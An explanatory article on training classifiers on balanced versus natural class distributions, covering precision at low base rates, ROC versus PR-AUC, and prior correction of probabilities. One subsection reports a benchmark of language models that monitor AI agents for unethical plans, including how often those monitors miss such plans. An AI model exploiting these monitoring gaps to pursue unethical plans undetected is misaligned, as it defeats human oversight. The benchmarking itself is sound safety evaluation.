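# Training on balanced versus real-world class distributions: resampling, overfitting and the gap to deployment performance

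## Rare classes, base rates and why training data are balanced

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups. Often the group people care about is rare, such as fraudulent payments, scans that show cancer, or files that contain malware. The rare group is called the positive class and the common one the negative class. A classifier's base rate is the share of positives among the cases it is used on. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and when one class is rare, developers often change the mix of examples before training, commonly until positives make up half. This is usually called balancing. Resampling is the broader term for any change to the class shares of a training set made by removing, repeating or synthesising examples.

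Base rates can be very low. The tutorial on imbalanced data from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, uses 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. The rate is somewhat higher in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,915 women, reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with the standard method and 6.4 with AI support. Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025).

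If a condition occurs in 1% of cases, a detector that labels every case negative is right 99% of the time but misses every positive. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly, so when one class is this small, accuracy almost entirely measures performance on the other.

### Three class ratios

People who discuss balancing can easily confuse the class ratios in the training set, in the test set and in deployment.

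Whoever builds a classifier can set the ratio of positives to negatives in the training data by discarding negatives or repeating positives. The ratio in the test data is also a choice, though often not a deliberate one. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), researchers tend to keep every positive, because positives are scarce, and only a sample of the negatives. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) also attributes the test ratio to selection bias and the cost of collecting a large enough set when there is one positive for every ten thousand negatives.

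Developers cannot choose the class ratio in the field, just as a hospital does not decide how many of its patients have a disease. That ratio may also vary or be unknown. Brabec and colleagues point out that base rates can differ between places where the same disease classifier is used. OpenAI had difficulty measuring the ratio when it estimated how many ChatGPT conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can change the reported numbers considerably.

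The natural distribution is the proportion of each class as it occurs in the field. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) write in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the final test should ideally follow this distribution, but they acknowledge that it is usually unknown.

### What one table of errors contains

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's right and wrong answers by class. Here is one for an invented detector that examines 10,000 cases at a base rate of 1%:

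| | Flagged as positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Actually negative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision, and report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.) The detector's accuracy is 94.85%, which is lower than that of the program that finds no positives, even though the detector finds four out of five.

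The true positive rate uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the row below it, so adding more negatives of the same kind changes neither rate, apart from chance variation. Precision uses both rows, so it does change. Saito and Rehmsmeier give an example with 20 cases and a classifier whose true positive rate is 0.6 and false positive rate is 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives. Its accuracy is 0.6 in both cases.

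Balanced accuracy, a common fix for the problem with accuracy, averages the success rates on the two classes. The always-negative program then drops to 50%, as it should, but the invented detector gets 87.5% even though six out of seven of its alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on spotting early cancerous change in the oesophagus, warns that a modest false positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when almost everyone examined is healthy.

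### Scores, thresholds and curves

The table describes the detector at one setting of its decision threshold. Most classifiers compute a score for each case and label the case positive if its score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A useless classifier gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the class ratio.

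The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way, and the area under it is PR-AUC. Random scoring gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives in the test set, which is 0.5 on balanced data, about 0.09 at one positive to ten negatives, and 0.01 for the detector above. A PR-AUC of 0.30 is therefore worse than random scoring on balanced data, but thirty times the random baseline for that detector.

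McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved a pair of formulas that make the relation exact. Write π for the share of positives in the test set, draw a positive at random, and set the threshold *t* at its score. Averaging over all such draws,

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

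where FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate at that threshold and the denominator is the share of all cases above it. ROC-AUC averages the false positive rates as they are. PR-AUC first divides each by the share of cases flagged, which is smallest at the top of the ranking, so mistakes among the highest scores weigh most. At the setting in the table the calculation is 1 − 0.99 × 0.05/0.0575, or about 0.14, which is the precision again.

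Researchers disagree about whether to report ROC-AUC or PR-AUC for rare classes. Saito and Rehmsmeier think that ROC plots mislead readers when data are imbalanced, because readers take a low false positive rate to mean that positive predictions are reliable. Brabec and colleagues also criticise ROC-AUC, because it can depend largely on false positive rates too high to tolerate in practice. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling ROC-AUC misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate the classes and nobody should expect it to measure usefulness as well. They fault PR-AUC for ignoring true negatives and lacking a clear interpretation. McDermott and colleagues think the choice should depend on whether mistakes at high scores matter more than mistakes at lower scores, not on class imbalance. They also show that choosing models by PR-AUC can favour subgroups in which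 positives are more frequent.

None of them disputes the arithmetic, which shows that ROC-AUC values from test sets with different class ratios are comparable as long as the cases within each class are of the same kind. PR-AUC values aren't comparable even then, and a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without the class ratio of its test set.

### When a score is a probability

A classifier can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, about one in ten of the cases to which it gives a probability of 10% will be positive. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its ROC-AUC was 0.91, but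 the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ROC-AUC at 0.91 but make the model useless for deciding on surgery.

The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, so lower is better. Like accuracy, it can look good on a rare class even when the model has no skill. Predicting the base rate π for every case gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. A low Brier score on a rare class is therefore evidence of skill only if it is below that baseline. The scaled Brier score makes this comparison. It is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline, so predicting the base rate for every case scores zero.

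A well-calibrated model can also appear to fail because of its decision threshold. By default, classifiers in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, label a case positive when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. At a base rate of 1%, a calibrated probability exceeds 0.5 only if the evidence favours "positive" by more than 99 to 1. Few cases may have evidence that strong, so the classifier may flag almost nothing even though its probabilities are right. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls such fixed cut-offs "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example in which the best threshold is around 0.02.

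A better way to choose a threshold is to weigh the harm from each kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues cite 10% as a common threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each operation on a woman who has cancer.

### Why developers began to balance

The best-known case comes from mammograms. In 2000 Nitesh Chawla, then a graduate student, was training a classifier to find calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Of the 11,183 samples, 260 were calcifications. *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Fernández, García and colleagues, 2018), a later review that Chawla co-wrote, describes what happened. His decision tree, which classifies samples through a series of simple tests, was about 97% accurate. He was delighted until he noticed that answering "no calcification" every time would have scored 97.68%. The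 tree was also poor at finding calcifications, and the two kinds of error were not equally serious, since a missed calcification could mean a missed cancer, while a false alarm meant further tests.

Balancing was by then an established response. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1996 study in which Solberg and Solberg had radar images of 42 oil slicks and 2,471 look-alikes. They drew 100 examples from each class, repeating slicks to reach that number, and trained a decision tree that misclassified 14% of the slicks and 4% of the look-alikes. Chawla tried the standard methods on the mammograms, found that they helped but not enough, and then developed SMOTE. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works citing the SMOTE paper by November 2026.

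The remedies now in use differ in what they touch:

- Undersampling discards negatives, usually at random, until the training set has the desired ratio.
- Oversampling by copying repeats the positives already in the set.
- Synthetic oversampling adds invented positives, which SMOTE places on the line between two neighbouring real ones.
- Class weighting leaves the data alone and counts errors on one class more heavily in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
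- Moving the threshold leaves the trained model alone as well and changes only the score at which a case counts as positive.

A more mechanical reason to balance training data is that neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and a batch may contain no positives. Google's *Datasets*, part of an introductory course, gives the example of 200 sunflowers and two roses, where most batches of 20 contain no rose. Removing sunflowers has a drawback, according to the course, because the model then learns from an "artificial world" where roses are more common than they really are.

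*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) formalizes balancing as training for a target population in which half the cases are positive, but the distribution of features within each class is unchanged (a change known as prior shift). If only 1% of cases will be positive in deployment, that is a strange target and needs a justification.

The mammograms show that accuracy was the wrong measure and that the tree was missing calcifications. That is a reason to change the measure and perhaps the threshold, but not quite a reason to balance the training set. So one question is whether balancing helps more than those simpler steps. Intharah and colleagues report that in independent studies the gains from SMOTE's successors shrink once researchers use strong learners and tuned thresholds.

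A result obtained at one class ratio may not hold at another. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a network that looks for internal waves, which travel beneath the sea surface, in satellite radar images. Its developers had trained and tested it on balanced data. Its precision was 0.794 in the test but 0.192 in operation. The paper attributes the gap to reporting precision at the wrong class ratio, although the gap was wider than its authors had expected from that alone.

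## What a balanced test set says about performance at a low base rate

Anyone who knows a detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can work out its precision at any base rate, without running a new test. Suppose the detector examines *N* cases and a share π of them are positive. It will flag TPR × π × *N* positives and FPR × (1 − π) × *N* negatives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

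$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones on a balanced test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, so its precision is about 95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999,000 negatives for every 1,000 positives. The detector still raises 900 correct alarms, but it also raises 49,950 false ones, so its precision is under 2%.

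| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.06 | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.5 | 0.77 | 94.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 5.5 | 0.26 | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 55.5 | 0.03 | 95.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls as precision falls, even though recall stays at 90%. Accuracy rises slightly because this detector is a little more accurate on negatives than on positives, and nearly all cases are now negatives.

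Dividing the flagged positives by the flagged negatives gives a version of the formula that is easier to use in one's head:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The last factor is 18 for this detector, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 18. If the base rate falls tenfold, the FPR must also fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 interactions, some of them attacks by impostors. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, and 8.3% if 0.1% are. At the lower attack rate, cutting wrong interruptions to 0.1% of harmless interactions brings precision back to 47.4%.

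Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the formula against real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector scans the price of S&P 500 futures and reports an economic announcement whenever the price moves sharply within two minutes. They ran it on three sets of candidate times and compared the results with official release dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, every candidate was a real announcement, and precision was 1.00. On first Fridays of the month, when 82% of candidates were real, it was 0.91. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when 10.5% were real, it was 0.183. The formula gave 0.177 for this third set, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 0.955.

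That prediction was so close partly because it used the third set's own TPR. The detector caught 126 of the 140 Federal Reserve statements (90%), but only about two-thirds of the real announcements in the third set. With a TPR of 90%, the formula would have given about 0.23, still much closer to the observed value than 0.955. Huang and colleagues derived the FPR from the detector's rule because the Federal Reserve calendar contains no negatives. They conclude that a test in which nearly every case is positive provides almost no evidence about the FPR.

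### Which metrics depend on the class ratio

The TPR, the FPR, balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC don't depend on the class ratio of the test set. Accuracy, precision, F1 and PR-AUC do.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different skill. They tested each on 10,000 cases with 50%, 10% and 1% positives, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's median ROC-AUC was the same at all three proportions, while its PR-AUC changed drastically. In a further simulation, a single point on one ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend for imbalanced data, also changed with the proportion of positives.

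If a paper gives the TPR and the FPR, readers can easily recompute precision and F1 for another class ratio. Converting a PR-AUC is harder because it requires the whole ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting a random classifier's score, dividing by that score, and rescaling between that score and 1. None of these removed the effect of the ratio, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. If a paper reports only a PR-AUC on balanced data, readers therefore cannot tell what the PR-AUC would be in the field.

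The class ratio can also change which classifier looks better. Brabec and colleagues use a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1% as an example. Compared with the detector in the table above, it misses four times as many positives but raises one-fiftieth as many false alarms. Its F1 is lower than the detector's on balanced data (0.75 versus 0.92) but higher at a base rate of 1% (0.71 versus 0.26). Brabec and colleagues show that rankings by PR-AUC can reverse in the same way, and they warn that researchers could pick the ratio at which their own method ranks best.

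They recommend plotting precision or F1 against the base rate, with the base rate on a logarithmic scale. For their example classifier, precision is about 86% at a base rate of 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%. Each curve describes only one threshold, which is a limitation when nobody has settled on a threshold yet. But the plot is useful to readers with different base rates, and to readers who don't know theirs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for kinds of request whose base rates differ. It adds that a defender can sometimes raise the base rate, for example by checking only high-value transfers.

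### How a high ROC-AUC can hide an unusable detector

A good value on a metric that doesn't depend on the class ratio doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous change in images of the oesophagus. The organisers tested final systems from eleven teams on 23,176 normal and 3,232 positive images. The best team had a ROC-AUC of 0.920. At the threshold that caught 90% of the positives, its precision was 0.320 on the full test set. The organisers then drew repeated samples with 100 normal images for each positive one, the ratio they expect in practice. On these samples, the team's median precision was 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one, and no team reached 0.04.

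By the formula, a precision of 0.320 on the full test set implies an FPR of about 27%. At 100 to 1, that FPR gives a precision of 0.033, close to the 0.035 that the organisers measured. On a balanced test set, the same system would have had a precision of about 0.77.

A ROC-AUC of 0.92 sounds much better than this because it reflects the average FPR, which is only 8%. But with 100 negatives per positive, even an FPR of 8% means eight false alarms for every positive in the data. A hospital that wants to catch 90% of the positives also has to set the threshold low enough to include the difficult ones, which raises the FPR well above the average.

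The order of the teams in the competition also changed, much as Brabec and colleagues describe. The team with the best PR-AUC on the full test set lost first place to another team at a class ratio of 100 to 1, although the new leader came first in only 58% of the samples.

A classifier can rank examples almost perfectly and still perform poorly because of its threshold. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors of AI-written text on Kazakh, using human passages from before ChatGPT. One language model that Ozaman trained for the task, mDeBERTa, had a ROC-AUC of 0.998. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught all the AI text from generators it had seen in training, but it also flagged 7.6% of the human passages. If 5% of submitted texts were AI-written, only about 41% of its flags would be correct. Two public detectors trained on English did far worse. At the same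 base rate, 93% of one's flags and 97% of the other's would be wrong.

A higher threshold solves much of the problem for mDeBERTa, but not for the public detectors. When Ozaman set the public detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of a separate sample of human Kazakh texts, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI text.

Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area under the ROC curve only up to an FPR of 10%. This separates classifiers that have the same ROC-AUC but differ in how many negatives they rank near the top, and it still doesn't depend on the class ratio. However, a 10% limit is too high for very rare classes. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that caught every positive at an FPR of 10% would have a precision of about 9%. The limit has to be chosen using the base rate, so the choice of metric depends on the class ratio even though the area itself doesn't.

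### How many negatives a test needs

Balanced test sets also tend to be small, because positives are scarce and the set holds only as many negatives as positives. This makes it hard to check that the FPR is low enough, because rare errors may not appear among so few negatives.

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 500 negatives. Its measured FPR is zero, so its computed precision is 100% at every base rate. But a detector with a true FPR of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^500 probability of raising no false alarms on 500 negatives, and this is above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.6%. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is therefore about 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of negatives gives nearly the same answer.) With a TPR of 90% and a base rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.6% gives a precision of 13%, so the test result is compatible with any precision from about 13% to 100%.

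To show that precision is at least 50% at that base rate, the developers would need to show that the FPR is below 0.09%, which takes about 3,300 negatives with no false alarms. Showing that precision is at least 90% would take about 30,000. Fewer positives are enough, because with 500 of them a measured TPR of 90% is accurate to within about three percentage points, and an error of that size hardly affects precision.

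A few false alarms can also decide a comparison between detectors. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. The best single detector and a system combining the scores of several detectors both had an accuracy of 94.7%. The single detector missed more of the generated faces but raised about 7 false alarms, against about 66 for the combined system. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision would be 0.57 and the combined system's 0.13, a more than fourfold difference despite their equal accuracy on the balanced set. The 0.57 is itself very uncertain, because 7 false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true FPR from 0.3% to 1.4%, and hence with a precision between 0.39 and 0.76.

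The same uncertainty affects thresholds. Ozaman chose thresholds that would flag 1% of human texts, using a sample of 391. Repeated sampling showed that with so few texts the true FPR at such a threshold can lie between 0.4% and 2.6%.

Brabec and colleagues proved a limit on how uncertain these errors can make precision. They divide the half-width of the confidence interval around the TPR by the estimated TPR, and do the same for the FPR. At any base rate, the gap between the highest and lowest precision compatible with the intervals is at most the larger of the two ratios. In their example the TPR is 0.6 ± 0.06 and the FPR is 0.001 ± 0.0001. Both ratios are 0.1, so the range of possible precision is never wider than 0.1. If the FPR is instead 0.001 ± 0.0005, its uncertainty is half of the estimate and the limit rises to 0.5. The exact calculation gives a range of up to 0.31, with precision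 anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66 at a base rate of about 0.15%.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 negatives produce only about ten false alarms, so a few more or fewer noticeably change the measured rate.

This affects how people should build test sets. Saito and Rehmsmeier would ideally have the final test follow the natural distribution, and one way to do that is to discard cases until the ratio is right. Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding any. They used a network that classifies photographs to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the images, and they wanted its precision-recall curve for a base rate of 1%. They could either keep every image and convert the precision with the formula, or discard nine-tenths of the images, all of them negatives, and keep 5,000. They tried discarding 30 times, with different random choices each time, and the resulting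 curves were scattered widely around the one from the full data.

Converting a balanced test set to a lower base rate seems right to methodologists on both sides if the goal is only to match a ratio, because the conversion uses the same positives and ten times as many negatives. A sample drawn directly from the field has a different advantage, because it contains the cases the detector will be used on.

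### A language-model benchmark at an 8% base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can monitor AI agents. A monitor reads the first steps of an agent's plan, each of which looks acceptable on its own, and predicts whether the plan will end in something unethical. The benchmark pairs each unethical plan with an ethical plan for the same task, so the classes are balanced. The paper also computes precision for a base rate of 8%.

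| Monitor | F1 on balanced data | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 0.896 |

Gemma3-27B has the best F1 in this table but the lowest precision at an 8% base rate, where about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The paper sets what it calls lenient requirements for a useful monitor, which must miss at most 25% of the unethical plans and have a precision of at least 70% at the assumed base rate. None of the models assessed this way met both requirements.

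F1 on a balanced test set can be a poor measure of performance. The smaller Gemma3-4B scored 0.667, better than gpt-oss-120B, but a program that flags every plan would get the same score, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. In four of the five subject areas, Gemma3-4B flagged all or nearly all of the plans, and its precision there was 0.080, the same as the base rate.

One of the main findings of *PreAct-Bench*, that step-by-step reasoning makes monitors worse, also reverses for Qwen3-8B when only 8% of plans are unethical. On the balanced test set, reasoning lowered the model's F1 from 0.727 to 0.627. With reasoning, the model catches fewer unethical plans but raises far fewer false alarms, so its precision at 8% rises from 0.445 to 0.828. F1 computed at that base rate is about 0.54 without reasoning and more than 0.6 with it.

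GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms in the test. Even if the test had included 1,000 ethical plans, that result would be consistent with an FPR as high as 0.3%. Such an FPR hardly matters at a base rate of 8%, where precision would still be about 95%, but precision could be as low as 70% at a base rate of 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

Those lower rates are worth considering because the 8% is roughly the share of users' chatbot requests that are malicious, which the authors acknowledge isn't the rate at which models misbehave. If 1% of an agent's plans were unethical, Gemma3-27B's precision would be about 6%.

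### What every conversion assumes

All of these calculations assume prior shift, meaning that the cases within each class stay the same. Brabec and colleagues build this into their definitions. Without that assumption, the TPR and FPR from the test don't apply in the field, and putting them into the formula gives the wrong answer. (Predicted probabilities need a correction of their own, which makes the same assumption.)

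An FPR is an average over a particular mix of negatives. In Ozaman's tests, mDeBERTa at its default threshold flagged 4.2% of human texts from educational sites, 10.3% of those from general web pages and 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. The last figure is high partly because the AI texts in the model's training data were shorter than the human ones. A school that checks short answers would have several times as many false alarms as it would expect from the overall FPR of 7.6%, whatever the base rate.

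A more basic flaw is that the real and generated face images Singh and colleagues used had been saved with different JPEG compression settings, so a program could tell them apart from the file header alone. On a second set, of 80 screenshots, the ROC-AUC of the best single detector dropped from 0.996 to 0.456, which is no better than chance given the sample size. It isn't clear whether the new kind of image or the loss of the compression clue caused the drop. Either way, the precision of 0.57 at a 1% base rate applies only to images like those in the first set.

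The positives can change too. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) measured how often deepfake detectors flag real smartphone photos, after setting each detector's threshold where it made both kinds of error equally often on a labelled set of real and fake images. One detector, UnivFD, flagged as few as 0.2% of the smartphone photos when the threshold was set with an older set of fakes, and 39.1% when it was set with a modern one. The photos were the same, so the second threshold must have been lower. Someone who had tested UnivFD only on the older fakes would have computed an excellent precision at any plausible base rate. Published malware scores have similar problems in addition to unrealistic class ratios.

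The formula can help detect such changes. The internal-wave network's precision fell from 0.794 to 0.192. If only the class ratio had changed, the base rate in operation would have to be about 6%. If waves were more common than that, the network must also have been making more errors within the classes.

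## How balancing changes predicted probabilities, and how to correct them

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities for a population in which half the cases are positive. Those probabilities are too high in deployment, where positives are rarer. A developer who knows the class ratios in training and deployment can often correct them with a single division.

The reason is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. For a case with features *x* and a base rate π,

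$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{positive})}{p(x\mid\text{negative})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone has looked at the case. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common such features are among positives and among negatives. Discarding negatives at random, or copying positives at random, changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. If we write the equation once for the training data and once for the field and divide one by the other, the likelihood ratio cancels:

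$$\frac{\text{odds in training}}{\text{odds in the field}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Balancing multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, which is the odds of a positive in the training set divided by the odds in the real population. With half the training cases positive and a base rate of 1%, that factor is 1 divided by 1/99, or 99. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, so the corrected odds are 19/99, which is a probability of about 0.16.

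This conversion is called prior correction, because statisticians call the base rate a prior. Like the precision formula, it assumes prior shift. Here is what it does to several scores from a classifier trained on balanced data:

| Score after balanced training | Probability at a 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
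| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The order of the rows is the same in every column, so the correction changes neither the ranking of cases nor the ROC-AUC.

Another version of the correction may be handier for developers who have undersampled. If they kept every positive and a share β of the negatives, a score *s* corresponds to a real-world probability of β*s*/(1 − *s* + β*s*). Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, credit this form to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues and point out that it only adds a constant, log β, to the log-odds. For the 1% example, that constant is −4.6.

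### Balancing and moving the threshold

If the base rate is 1%, a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability of 0.01. With the default threshold of 0.5, this classifier therefore flags the same cases as one trained on the natural distribution with a threshold of 0.01, provided that both have learned the same likelihood ratios. In general, the equivalent threshold for the classifier trained on the natural distribution is the base rate.

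Whether that is a good threshold depends on what errors cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a case pays off when its probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

A threshold of 0.01 is therefore right if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, balancing the classes and using a threshold of 0.5 would imply that a miss is 999 times as harmful. There is no reason the harm from a missed case should depend on how rare the class is in this way.

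Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to choose the training ratio if the costs are known. Suppose a learning method uses a threshold of *p*₀ and the costs call for a threshold of *p*\*. The number of negatives in the training set should then be multiplied by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For example, a natural training set might have 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, with a learner that uses a threshold of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *p*\* is 0.1 and the number of negatives should be multiplied by 1/9. That leaves 1,100 negatives, or eleven for every positive. A fully balanced set would be correct only if *p*\* were 0.01. Developers may weight, delete or duplicate negatives to reach the right number, as long as the mix of cases among them stays the same.

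Elkan proved this result but advises against using it with the standard learning methods of the time, because changing the class ratio should have little effect on what they learn. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately and then multiplies by the class shares, so a new training ratio changes only those shares. A decision tree picks the test that best separates the classes at each step, using a formula for how mixed a group of examples is. Elkan proved that with one such formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of positives in the group, the tree picks the same test at every class ratio. The more common formulas do depend on the ratio, but they have similar shapes, so Elkan expects the effect to be small.

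Pruning, which removes branches that don't seem to help, is much more sensitive to class balance. C4.5, a widely used tree program, often prunes a tree for a rare class down to a single node that labels everything negative. Balancing would prevent this, but so would leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities, which is closer to what Elkan recommends. The general advice is to train on the data as they are and then make decisions from the estimated probabilities.

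Probabilities are also useful when costs differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, while approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. A bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only if it is above about 15%, and no single training ratio can produce both thresholds.

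Elkan's argument concerned naive Bayes and single decision trees, and it relied on other people's experiments for evidence. Two decades later, clinical researchers studied the same question with other models, because doctors and patients often see the predicted risk itself and not just a yes-or-no flag.

### What clinical studies found

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, studied logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds. They simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, between 3 and 24 features, and 30%, 10% or 1% positives. They trained on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, copying or SMOTE, and then tested every model on 100,000 new cases with the natural ratio.

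Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It is negative for a model that overestimates. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, the medians were −0.7 or lower when the original data had 30% positives, −2.1 or lower when it had 10%, and −4.5 or lower when it had 1%. Bayes' rule predicts −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6, so the constant derived above accounts for nearly all of the miscalibration.

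Balancing also did not improve ranking. In every scenario, models trained on the original data had a median ROC-AUC at least as high as those trained on balanced data. Undersampling often reduced ROC-AUC, mostly when there were few positives and many features. At 1% positives and a threshold of 0.5, models trained on the original data typically found no positives, which is the failure that leads people to balance. Lowering the threshold to the base rate fixed this about as well as balancing did.

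The same paper gives a real example, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths on it. The data covered 3,369 premenopausal patients, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. The ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. At a threshold of 0.5, the original models caught about 30% of the malignant tumours. Moving the threshold to 0.192 or balancing the data raised this to between 69% and 75%. But the balanced models overestimated the risk of malignancy, with calibration intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, close to the −1.44 that Bayes' rule predicts for this training set.

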